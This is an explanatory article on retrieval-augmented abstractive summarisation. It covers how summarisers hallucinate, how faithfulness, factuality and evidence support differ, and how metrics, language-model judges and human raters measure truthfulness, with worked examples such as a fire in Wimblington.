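# Retrieval-augmented abstractive summarisation and the truthfulness of generated summaries

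## What does it mean to add retrieval to a summariser, and what counts as truthful?

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to produce a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one, called the source document. An extractive summariser copies sentences unchanged from the source, while an abstractive summariser writes its own. An extractive summary can mislead by separating a pronoun from the name it referred to or by omitting a qualification in the next sentence, but it cannot introduce a place name that the source lacks. An abstractive summary usually reads better and can merge points from distant paragraphs. However, it may contain any word in the model's vocabulary, including names, dates and places with no basis in the source. Researchers call such unsupported content hallucination.

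In retrieval-augmented summarisation, the system searches a collection of texts and gives the retrieved passages to the abstractive model before it writes, usually alongside the source document. The hope is that supplying the right facts will reduce guesswork. Whether the summaries become more truthful, or only more fluent and closer to what a person would have written, depends in part on which of several meanings of "truthful" is used.

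### Why a summariser writes what its source does not support

Until about 2022 the standard way to build an abstractive summariser was to train it on many thousands of source documents, each paired with a reference summary by a human writer. Call the source document x and the summary y, a sequence of words y₁, y₂ and so on. The model assigns the summary a probability, one word at a time:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

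Each factor is the probability of the next word, given the source document x and the words so far. Training adjusts the model to make the reference summaries as probable as possible. This objective does not check the words against x. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out that a summary can be inconsistent with its source and still have a reasonably high likelihood.

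The training data make this worse. XSum, a widely used dataset, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, each of which is the introductory sentence the journalist wrote to go above the article. Journalists put details in that sentence, such as a first name or a county, that they don't repeat in the body. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, counted the places named in XSum's reference summaries and could not find 59.9% of them in the articles.

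Suppose a training article describes a fire in a village, and its reference summary names the county, which the article doesn't mention. The model can improve its score on that pair only by using whatever weak clues the article offers to raise the probability of a county name. Over many such pairs, it learns to name a county in summaries of fires, and it does the same when given a new article. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes this as blind imitation of noisy training data.

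Today's large language models mostly summarise on instruction, without special training on a dataset like XSum, so this cause probably matters less than it did. But they still choose each word by its probability, and they learned a great deal about the world in training, which can slip into a summary.

### Faithful, factual, supported by the evidence

One of the BBC articles in XSum is about a fire at Plasgran in Manea Road, Wimblington. The excerpt that Dong and colleagues print doesn't name the county. A summarisation model produced a summary that placed the fire at a recycling centre "in Oxfordshire". A correction step that drew on an outside database changed this to "a plastic recycling centre in Cambridgeshire". Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire, and the journalist's own summary also names that county.

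Is the corrected summary truthful? There are three standards to hold it to.

- Faithfulness: the source document supports every claim in the summary.
- Factuality: every claim in the summary is true of the world, whether or not the source document contains it.
- Evidence support: the source document and the retrieved passages, taken together, support every claim in the summary.

The table applies them to single claims about the fire. The last row is hypothetical.

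| Claim | Faithful? | Factual? | Supported by the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 75 firefighters worked into the night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The fire was in Oxfordshire | No | No | No |
| The fire was in Cambridgeshire (nothing retrieved) | No | Yes | No |
| The fire was in Cambridgeshire (a record of Wimblington's county retrieved) | No | Yes | Yes |
| The fire was in Oxfordshire (a mistaken gazetteer entry retrieved) | No | No | Yes |

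Retrieval provides support for the previously unsupported Cambridgeshire claim but does not change its faithfulness. The evidence itself can be wrong, so a summariser that repeats an error from a gazetteer makes a supported claim that still misinforms the reader.

Both counties are extrinsic hallucinations, claims that the source document neither supports nor contradicts and that may be true or false. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents what the source document contains. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article about the 2016 London mayoral contest, in which Sadiq Khan appears as the likely rival of the Conservative candidate, Zac Goldsmith. One model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". The name and the office both come from the article, but the model combined them wrongly. Their definition of hallucination excludes paraphrase and anything a reader could infer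 from the document. It is not always clear what counts as inference, since a reader who knows the Fens will "infer" Cambridgeshire from Wimblington without noticing that the knowledge came from elsewhere.

The phrase "factual faithfulness" combines the first two standards, but a summary can meet one without meeting the other. The corrected fire summary names the right county, which the source doesn't mention. A single pass-or-fail grade can't record both that the county is correct and that the source doesn't support it. Dong and colleagues also use "faithful" for both relations, but they specify whether they mean faithful to the document or to the world.

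Researchers have not agreed on which standard a summariser should meet. Maynez and colleagues take the lenient view that an addition is acceptable if it improves the summary and is factual given the document and relevant background knowledge. Cao and colleagues agree, and give a persuasive example. An article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but the model's summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps anyone who has forgotten who he was. That addition would break the stricter rule used by Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection and publishes a ranking of language models. Vectara instructs the models it tests to use only the given passage, not their internal knowledge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses human annotations with a separate label, "benign", for information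 that is absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. It excludes benign cases from its tests of hallucination detectors as too ambiguous, whereas an earlier evaluation on the same data counted them as consistent with the source.

Whether a summary should include facts that its source lacks depends on its use. The reader of a news digest is better off with the county, but a lawyer who wants a witness statement summarised needs a summary that adds nothing to what the witness stated, even if it is true. Factuality also depends on the date. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata, the database they used, listed Joe Biden as President of the United States, while the news articles came from various years. A fact that was correct on the day of retrieval can make a summary of an older article wrong.

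### How often summaries go wrong

The historical starting point is the human evaluation that Maynez and colleagues ran on 500 XSum articles. Three trained annotators read each article with five one-sentence summaries, four by models and one by the journalist, and marked every span of words that the article did not support. For the best system, a network initialised from the pretrained language model BERT, 26.9% of the summaries were faithful, meaning that they had no marked spans. Annotators then checked the unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search and found that a further 7.8% of the system's summaries were factual. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of this system's hallucinations were erroneous, but their percentages give about 89%, since 7.8 out of the 73.1% of summaries with a hallucination were factual. A summary counted as factual only when all three annotators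 agreed, so some of the remainder may have been disputed rather than plainly false.

The journalists' own sentences scored 23.1% on faithfulness, lower than the best model. Maynez and colleagues assumed these sentences were factual and did not check them. A true and well-informed sentence can therefore score low on faithfulness, and a model that learns to imitate such sentences learns to add information without the journalist's knowledge of what to add. ROUGE, the usual automatic score, measures word overlap between a generated summary and a human-written reference. In this study, its single-word version correlated at only 0.197 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness.

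A year later Cao and colleagues got a milder result with a stronger model, BART. They labelled all 2,838 entities, such as names, dates and numbers, in 800 of its XSum summaries. Of these entities, 15.54% were hallucinated and factual, 14.83% were hallucinated and non-factual (which included anything they could not verify online), and 1.94% were intrinsic errors. About half of the added entities were true, compared with roughly a tenth of the hallucinating summaries in the earlier study. The better model explains some of that difference. The unit of counting must explain some too, because the earlier study counted a whole summary as false if it contained one false addition, while Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately.

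Those models are long obsolete. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five datasets, from very long documents to European Union law. Automatic checkers split each summary into single claims and looked for support only in the source document. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.80, which would mean that 20% to 28% of their claims were unsupported.

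That probably overstates the error rate. The same checkers gave the human reference summaries only 0.69 to 0.85, and professional writers are unlikely to go wrong so often. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for the general public, the human writers scored below every model because they had explained the science with background knowledge that the papers do not contain. Their scores recovered when Liu and colleagues let the checkers consult the web as well as the paper. On the other four datasets, the human summaries scored highest even when checked against the source alone. Human raters also judged the references more faithful than the models' summaries on all five datasets, so the gap is real, though its size is uncertain.

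In late 2025, Vectara reported much lower numbers. It had models summarise more than 7,700 articles and used its own automatic detector to count the summaries that contained a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both exceeded 10%. Rates rose with the length and difficulty of the article.

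These two sets of figures are inconsistent. If a quarter of all claims lacked support, and a summary held ten claims that failed independently, about 94% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim. The documents differ, but most of the discrepancy probably comes from the checkers. Tamber and colleagues compared existing detectors with human labels on four datasets, and all had an average balanced accuracy below 78%, where guessing gives 50%. We can safely conclude that strong models of 2025 and 2026 still add unsupported claims even when given the whole source and told to stay within it, but the checkers are not accurate enough to establish a precise rate.

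### From search to summary

A retrieval-augmented summariser works in five steps.

1. The system forms a query from the source document. It may use the whole text, the opening sentences, the names in it, or a question that a language model writes. For the fire, "Wimblington" would do.
2. It searches a collection for passages that match the query, by keywords, by vectors, or by both.
3. A second, slower model reads the query together with each of the top passages and puts them in a better order. This is reranking.
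4. The system joins the best few passages to the source document, normally with labels or separators between them.
5. The summariser reads the combined text and writes the summary.

The usual method of keyword search is BM25. It gives a passage d a score for a query q by adding up, over the words t of the query,

IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) )

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in the passage d, |d| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length in the collection. IDF(t) is a weight that is higher for words that are rarer in the collection, so "Wimblington" counts for far more than "fire". The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a word can raise the score, and b sets how strongly long passages are penalised. BM25 works well for rare names but does not match synonyms.

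Dense retrieval matches texts by meaning instead of exact words. A neural network turns the query and every passage into vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers or more. It is trained so that texts on the same subject get vectors that point in similar directions. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the query's. A query about a "blaze" can then find a passage about a "fire", but it may also find one about a similar fire in another village.

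With a retrieved passage z, plain summarisation, p(y | x), becomes p(y | x, z): the probability of the summary given the source document and the passage. Usually there are several passages, of uncertain relevance. Patrick Lewis and colleagues, who introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) under that name in 2020, dealt with this by averaging. Their RAG-Sequence model computes

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x; η) · p(y | x, z; θ)

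where the sum runs over the k passages that the search ranks highest. In a summariser, x is the source document, y a complete candidate summary and z one retrieved passage. The first factor, p(z | x; η), is the weight that the retriever, with its trained parameters η, gives to that passage. The second is the probability that the generator, with parameters θ, assigns to the whole summary when it reads the source with that one passage. The sign is ≈ because the sum leaves out everything in the collection below the top k.

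An example with invented numbers shows how the passage weights affect the result. Suppose one passage, with weight 0.8, gives Wimblington's county as Cambridgeshire, and another, with weight 0.2, describes a fire near Oxford. If the generator gives the Cambridgeshire summary a probability of 0.6 with the first passage and 0.1 with the second, that summary's total is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. If the Oxfordshire summary gets 0.01 and 0.4, its total is 0.088, so the Cambridgeshire summary is more probable. Swapping the two weights makes the Oxfordshire summary more probable, with 0.322 against 0.20.

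The weight measures relevance as the retriever learned it, and the second factor measures how likely the wording is, but neither measures truth. Most current systems drop the sum and put all the passages in one prompt, so the generator has to separate good passages from bad ones.

### What the retrieved text is for

The same machinery serves four purposes, and they bear on truthfulness in very different ways.

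A system can retrieve exemplars, which are summaries of other documents for the model to imitate. An exemplar shows how long a summary should be, what tone it should take, and what sort of facts it should include. Exemplars could indirectly improve faithfulness if they keep close to their own sources and the model imitates this. They could equally harm it if the model copies their contents as well as their form, for example by putting the county of last year's fire in a summary of this year's. Because an exemplar holds no information about the document being summarised, it should not count as a retrieved passage when anyone judges evidence support.

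When a system retrieves outside background knowledge, however, the retrieved content is meant to appear in the summary. The typical case is a lay summary, a plain-language account of a research paper for readers without specialist training. These readers need definitions and examples that the paper omits, which the literature calls elaborative explanation. A model can write these additions from memory, but it should get more of them right when it works from an encyclopaedia entry, which also gives a checker something to compare them with. Retrieval can therefore improve both factuality and evidence support, although each added explanation lowers faithfulness in the strict sense, however good the explanation is.

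Retrieved facts can also be used to correct a draft, as in the Wimblington case. After the summariser writes the draft, the system looks up facts connected with the names in the source and replaces the names in the draft that do not fit. This method targets false extrinsic claims. It is ideal for correcting a wrong county, because only one word needs to change and a database contains the one right answer. An error in how the names relate to each other is much harder to correct this way. The corrected fire summary still begins with a large fire that "has broken out", although by then the fire had been under control since the night before, and facts about Cambridgeshire cannot correct that error.

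Finally, the system can search inside the source document and pass on only the parts that matter. This helps when a source is too long for the model to take in, or to use well. Liu and colleagues found signs of the second problem even in 2026 models. On SciNews, where language-model judges scored faithfulness on a five-point scale, human summaries led the models' by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.57 for the longest third. When the selected passages z replace the full text, the model computes p(y | z), and since z is part of x, evidence support and faithfulness become the same thing. Of the four uses, this one has the most direct route to a more faithful summary. However, the search may select a passage that reports a finding and leave out a later one that withdraws it. The summary will then agree with every passage the model received but misrepresent the document.

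## How is truthfulness measured when part of a summary comes from outside the source?

Researchers designed the standard faithfulness metrics for summarisers that use only the source document. These metrics score how well the source supports the summary. Retrieval adds a third text, and if a metric doesn't check the retrieved passages, it gives a fact that the summariser took from an encyclopaedia the same score as one that the summariser invented.

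### How the metrics reach a score

Several metrics rely on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced an early one, FactCC, in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They had no large collection of summaries labelled as right or wrong, so they made one from single sentences in news articles. They produced correct variants by translating sentences into another language and back, and incorrect variants by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by inserting or deleting "not". They then trained the language model BERT to classify a sentence as consistent or inconsistent with an article, given both texts.

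On 503 sentences from real summarisation systems, FactCC's accuracy was 74% with both classes weighted equally. BERT trained on ordinary NLI data scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The names and numbers swapped into FactCC's training examples came from elsewhere in the same article, so it learned to catch intrinsic errors. Its training set contained no outside background, true or false.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, found that NLI models go wrong when they have to take in a whole document at once. One model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. Their metric, SummaC, compares every source sentence with every summary sentence instead. For that example, the entailment probabilities were:

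| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best match | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the best matches, giving (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Removing the third sentence would raise the score to 0.985, whether that sentence was a falsehood or a useful definition, because the score uses only the probability of entailment, which is low for both neutral and contradicted sentences. Laban and colleagues intend this, since they built SummaC to find inconsistency and call a summary that adds correct background "accurate but inconsistent". A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the best match with the output of a small trained layer applied to the whole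 column of probabilities.

AlignScore has the same structure but uses longer pieces of the source. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), its developers trained a model on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including NLI, question answering and fact verification, to judge whether a context supports a claim. The metric cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages these scores. Wang and colleagues also found that its scores could be wrong after small changes in spelling or punctuation. Misspelling the Archduchess "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze" lowered one score only from 0.99 to 0.97, while removing the comma from "2,000 ft" lowered another from 0.98 to 0.02.

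*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a question-answering metric. It picks noun phrases out of the summary, generates a question that each phrase answers, has a second model answer the question from the source, and compares the two answers. In their toy example, the Knicks beat the Rockets in the source but beat the Bucks in the summary. The question "Who did the Knicks beat?" gets the answer "the Rockets" from the source, which overlaps little with "the Bucks", so the score is low. If the source doesn't contain an answer to a question, that question scores zero, a rule that Fabbri and colleagues call the answerability penalty. For the Wimblington fire, a question about the county would therefore score zero whether the summary had Oxfordshire or Cambridgeshire.

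Claim-by-claim checking breaks the summary into smaller pieces. *FActScore* (2023) uses "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the number of atomic facts supported by a chosen knowledge source, divided by the total number in the text. It can measure faithfulness, evidence support or something close to factuality, depending on the knowledge source. The score does not penalise omissions, so a system can raise it by writing less. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the method: whether a fact is supported is not open to debate, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the knowledge source neither conflict nor overlap. Information in search results often does conflict or overlap.

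Splitting a text too finely can also cause errors. Kriman's student project, *Measuring Text Summarization Factuality Using Atomic Facts Entailment Metrics* (2024), compared each atomic fact in a summary with each one in its source, one pair at a time, and fed the results to a simple classifier. The classifier was 52% accurate on a sample of about 70 summaries, against 75% for GPT-3.5. In one football report, Williams scored Barrow's opener, Yates scored the winner and Barrow won 2–1, but the summary said Williams scored twice. None of those three facts contradicts the summary by itself, but together they do. SummaC can make the opposite mistake, because a true claim that combines two source sentences may get little support from either.

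### Language models as judges

A researcher can also give a general-purpose language model the source and the summary and ask it to judge whether the summary is truthful. This is now common, partly because the researcher can adapt the instructions, for example by including the retrieved passages and asking the model to label true additions separately from false ones. However, recent checks against human labels give mixed results.

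*Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The worst, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on up to 29%. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that newer judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims in search answers. Two people who labelled 49 of those claims agreed on 88%, so the better judges agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement.

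A model judge that agrees well with human labels on one sample may not do so on the next. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), the judge Kimi had a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.71 with human labels, both on the sample used to tune the instructions and on new examples. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which the researchers had used to tune those instructions, fell from 0.56 to 0.35 on the new examples. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges also give different ratings when they rate the same text again, and that the judge with the best overall accuracy was not the best on every dataset. A model judge's score therefore means little unless the researchers have checked that judge on the kind of summary they are studying.

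### Why true background lowers the score

Suppose a summariser that reads only a research paper writes 8 claims, of which the paper supports 7 and 1 is false. When it can also use retrieved passages, it writes 10 claims: the same 7, 2 true claims from the passages, and 1 false claim. Assume everything in the paper is true and the false claim appears in neither the paper nor the passages.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
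|---|---|---|
| Claims in the summary | 8 | 10 |
| Supported by the source document | 7 | 7 |
| True additions from retrieved passages | 0 | 2 |
| False claims | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness | 7/8 = 87.5% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Factuality | 7/8 = 87.5% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Evidence support | 7/8 = 87.5% | 9/10 = 90% |

Retrieval makes the summary much worse by faithfulness and slightly better by factuality, but the summary contains one false claim either way. Factuality rises only because the added true claims make the false one a smaller share of the total. If the summariser had added 12 true claims instead of 2, factuality would have reached 95% with the same mistake. The result would not change in a ranking like Vectara's, which counts the summaries containing any unsupported claim. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret without the number of false claims.

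Some metrics also penalise true background in real summaries. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) reports a pilot study of 88 lay summaries of clinical trials, written by language models, in which human annotators had judged every addition to be factual. Deleting the sentences that held these additions should not have changed the score on a good measure of factuality, but QAFactEval rose by 6.0%, AlignScore by 4.9% and SummaC by 1.9%. In a second test, on 60 summaries, You and Guo deleted only false additions, and the same three metrics rose again. A higher score on these metrics may therefore result from removing either false claims or true background.

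### PlainFact and PlainQAFact

The same researchers then built a dataset, PlainFact, to find out how much of a good lay summary comes from outside its source. It pairs 200 human-written lay summaries of medical research, mainly Cochrane systematic reviews, with their scientific abstracts. Annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences labelled 1,213 of the 2,740 summary sentences (44%) as elaborative explanations and the rest as simplifications of something in the abstract. About two thirds of the explanations had no corresponding sentence in the abstract to check them against.

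Annotators classed 533 of the explanations as background, 82 as definitions and 10 as examples, but they put 512 under methods and results. A reader can check what causes gout in a textbook, but not what a particular review found. The summary writers had also written the full reviews, and many of the 512 sentences probably report details that didn't fit in the abstract. If so, they count as additions only because the dataset treats the abstract as the source document.

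PlainQAFact is a metric that extends the question-answering approach to cover explanations. It works in five steps.

1. A classifier labels each sentence of the summary as a simplification or an explanation.
2. For each explanation, a search finds relevant passages in medical textbooks and in StatPearls, a collection of clinical reference articles.
3. One model picks key phrases from the sentence, and another writes a question for each.
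4. A question-answering model looks for the answers. It reads the abstract alone for a simplification, and the abstract plus the retrieved passages for an explanation.
5. The metric compares these answers with the original phrases.

If the summary has n simplifications with an average score of s, and m explanations with an average score of e, its overall score is (n·s + m·e) / (n + m).

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o create false summaries by altering every sentence of each real one, for example by changing a number or a name or by negating the sentence. They then measured how well each metric told the real summaries from the altered ones, and reported the results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a metric gives a randomly chosen real summary a higher score than a randomly chosen altered one. On the scale used here, guessing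 gives 50 and a perfect metric gets 100.

On summaries cut down to their explanations, PlainQAFact's AUC was 72.7 with only the abstract and 81.0 with passages from the textbooks and StatPearls added. The passages therefore led it to rank about 8 more pairs in every 100 correctly (the 99% confidence interval for the gain is 3.7 to 13.0). The abstract still mattered, since the AUC was only 75.4 with the passages alone. On complete summaries the gain was much smaller, from 94.3 to 96.4, and QAFactEval also reached 96.4 without retrieval. This is unsurprising when every sentence in a false summary contains an alteration, because the simplifications alone are enough to show that the summary is false.

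GPT-4o, used as a judge, did better than PlainQAFact on PlainFact. It scored 99.2 on complete summaries, and 88.7 against PlainQAFact's 83.3 on explanations that annotators had picked out by hand. The researchers count it against GPT-4o that its scores varied much more from run to run, but some of that variation came from their setting its temperature to 1.0, which makes a model's output more random.

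One reason for caution about these results is that annotators often disagreed about the labels. The two annotators for each summary had a kappa of only 0.43 on whether a sentence was a simplification or an explanation. Given the 44% to 56% split between the labels, that corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 72%, compared with about 51% if both had labelled at random. In one disagreement, an annotator had missed the part of the abstract that supported the sentence "Most participants were middle-aged". The classifier that decides when PlainQAFact retrieves was trained on these labels and was right on 77% of test sentences.

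The errors are also artificial. A language model that summarises badly tends to make one or two plausible mistakes in an otherwise sound text, whereas GPT-4o, following its instructions, wrote sentences such as one that called the skin patch and the vaginal ring "five methods of birth control". The instructions also allowed it to replace a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", which can leave a sentence true. GPT-4o's near-perfect score as a judge measures how well it detected alterations it had made itself.

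Results are much weaker on FareBio, a dataset of 175 lay summaries by seven language models. The models made these mistakes themselves, so this test is the closest to real use. PlainQAFact's AUC was 66.1, with a 99% interval from 48.8 to 82.1, so it may have done no better than guessing. GPT-4o fell to 75.7, and QuestEval, an older question-answering metric without retrieval, came first with 86.4. Problems with the data partly explain these results. When You and Guo examined 109 errors by their metric, they traced 52 to wrong labels in FareBio, and only 33 of the summaries they built from it counted as non-factual. But 16 of the errors arose because the metric had not selected a number to ask about, which is a serious gap in medicine. On FareBio's explanations alone, PlainQAFact came first, but its lead was not statistically significant.

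PlainQAFact is a sensible way to give summaries credit for true background information. The gain from 72.7 to 81.0 is good evidence that a checker needs outside text to judge claims that come from outside the source, but it does not yet show that the metric can find the errors summarisers actually make.

### When the retrieved passage is wrong

Once a metric accepts retrieved text as evidence, it can make the opposite mistake. If it uses the same incorrect gazetteer entry as the summariser, it will score the false "Oxfordshire" claim as fully supported. In the worked example, if the one false claim had come from an incorrect retrieved passage, evidence support would rise to 100% while factuality stayed at 90%.

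These metrics check a summary against a given source, so a summary that repeats an error in the source can still score well. FActScore measures precision relative to whatever knowledge source the evaluator supplies, and Kriman explicitly assumes that the retrieved document is correct. Conflicting passages add a further problem for metrics that keep only the best match, as SummaC and AlignScore do. If one passage has Cambridgeshire and another has Oxfordshire, a summary with either county will score well.

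You and Guo did not plant false passages, so we can't tell from their results how often such passages would lead PlainQAFact to give a false claim a high score. Their error analysis does show that an irrelevant passage can lower a true claim's score. One lay summary correctly described the contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square. The search returned a passage about dressing a skin graft, the question-answering model gave "Nonstick dressing Petrolatum-infused gauze strip" as the answer, and the sentence got a low score.

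An evaluator can reduce the risk of accepting retrieved errors as true by checking additions against evidence that the summariser never saw. This helps only if that evidence is independent of the collection the summariser searched, since two reference works may repeat the same error. Reporting support from the source separately from support found only in retrieved passages also shows readers how much of the score depends on retrieval.

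### Metrics on long documents

Selecting passages from within the source avoids the problem of outside evidence, but the source is usually too long for the older metrics to read. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six metrics, including AlignScore and both versions of SummaC, on science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and sets of computer science papers. Average source lengths ranged from about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. For each summary sentence, their program retrieved the most similar source sentences and added the neighbouring ones. It then scored the summary sentence against each of these snippets and kept the best score, so the measurement also depended on retrieval.

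GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways intended to leave its truthfulness unchanged, such as paraphrasing it, shortening it or simplifying its sentences. A reliable metric would give the original and the rewrite the same score. On the legal summaries, AlignScore dropped from 0.52 to 0.38 after paraphrasing and to 0.42 after shortening. Paraphrasing also lowered SummaC-Conv from 0.33 to 0.21. MiniCheck, a newer classifier that can process about 32,000 tokens, was far steadier. Five of the seven rewrites changed its score of 0.84 by no more than 0.01.

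The largest drops came when GPT-4o rephrased summaries using negation. MiniCheck fell to 0.40 on the legal texts, and another metric, UniEval, fell from 0.82 to 0.39. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this to the metrics failing to recognise logically equivalent statements, but their data suggest that many of the rewrites were not equivalent. An automatic check flagged between 54% and 68% of the sentences in these rewrites as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for the other six kinds of rewrite. In one of their examples, the original states that a type of neural network learns from observations of fluid dynamics and the rewrite states that it does not, so a metric should score the rewrite lower.

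Two other findings matter more for retrieval. When the researchers widened each snippet from one source sentence to five, AlignScore's average on the legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64, although the summaries were unchanged. Scores from studies with different snippet lengths are therefore not comparable. Inserting an unrelated sentence copied from the source also tended to raise scores, for example from 0.52 to 0.58 for AlignScore on the legal texts. This means a summariser that copies more will score as more faithful on these metrics, even if what it copies is irrelevant.

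The stress test shows that the metrics are unstable, but it included no human judgements, so it can't show which scores were right. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with human judgements, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On news summaries, its question-answering metric, built on a 32-billion-parameter language model, reached 0.68 for consistency. On long government reports, the metric's correlation was between 0.03 and 0.27, depending on how it compared answers, and that of the older QuestEval was −0.18. That comparison used only 17 reports, so the figures are rough, but they give no reason to trust either metric on such documents.

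### What human raters can settle

Every figure for a metric's accuracy depends on human labels, which are less reliable than they seem. Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect labels through crowdsourcing platforms, but the annotators agreed too little for the labels to be usable, so they labelled the test sentences themselves. They cite an earlier study in which agreement on factual consistency reached a kappa of 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example. According to Laban and colleagues, most datasets of this kind have three annotations per example.

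Adding raters does not improve a measure of truthfulness if they are judging something else. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. One model judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were statistically reliable, so they were not rating at random. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's scores did, and a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. Crowdworkers may have been responding to how well a summary read, although the correlations alone can't establish that. Researchers who report a metric's agreement with humans therefore need to specify who the raters were.

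Non-experts can still answer some questions well. As the intended readers of a lay summary, they can say whether they understood it and which terms still confused them. They can often judge whether a short passage supports a claim when they see the two side by side. They are poorly placed to judge whether a fluent definition of a disease is correct or whether a summary has dropped the most important qualification, and few will read a long report closely enough to notice that a claim in the summary is missing from it. Looking things up helps with names and dates, as when Maynez and colleagues had annotators consult Wikipedia, but it helps less with medical claims that take training to interpret.

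PlainFact's annotators had biomedical degrees, but even they judged only where each sentence came from. You and Guo assumed that the original summaries were true because the researchers who did the reviews had written them. Nobody can assume that about summaries written by a model, so someone with the relevant training has to check the additions. Non-experts can reduce the specialist's work by first marking every claim that the source plainly supports. In the worked example, that would leave a specialist 3 claims to check instead of 10.

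## Do retrieved example summaries improve accuracy or only style?

A retrieved example summarises a different document, so it can usually make the generated summary more faithful only indirectly, by helping the model find and state what the source contains.

### From templates to retrieved summaries

Some early summarisers filled in handwritten templates. A template for stock market news might have slots for a region, a percentage and a direction. These templates read well but take a lot of work to write and can't cover every subject. *Retrieve, Rerank and Rewrite* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2018) used existing summaries instead, and called them "soft" templates because the system needs no rules to build a new summary from them. The survey *From Standard Summarization to New Tasks and Beyond* (2020) defines soft editing as editing that can reuse some of a template's words, whereas hard editing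 has to keep the template's pattern.

The Re3Sum system generated headlines from the opening sentences of news articles. It searched 3.8 million training pairs for similar sentences and took the headlines of the top 30. A small network predicted how well each would score on ROUGE against the reference headline, and the system kept the one with the highest predicted score as a template. A recurrent network then generated a new headline from the input sentence and the template.

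ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, rose from 35.01 without templates to 37.04 with them. The output also became more stable, with the number of headlines under three words falling from 53 to one in a test set of 1,951. Cao, Li and colleagues also counted names that appeared in neither the source sentence nor the reference. The templates averaged 0.51 such names, the model without templates 0.34, and Re3Sum 0.30. Re3Sum therefore discarded most of these names when they appeared in its templates, and it may have invented slightly fewer of its own than the model without templates did.

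That count misses errors that don't involve names. One source sentence reported that India's children were getting overweight and that the government was asking schools to ban junk food. Without a template, the model wrote "india's children getting fatter", which is faithful but omits the main news, the government's request. Re3Sum retrieved a headline about South Korean schools banning junk food and wrote "indian schools to ban junk food". This summary captures the main point and names the right country, but it presents the request as a decision, like the one in the Korean headline.

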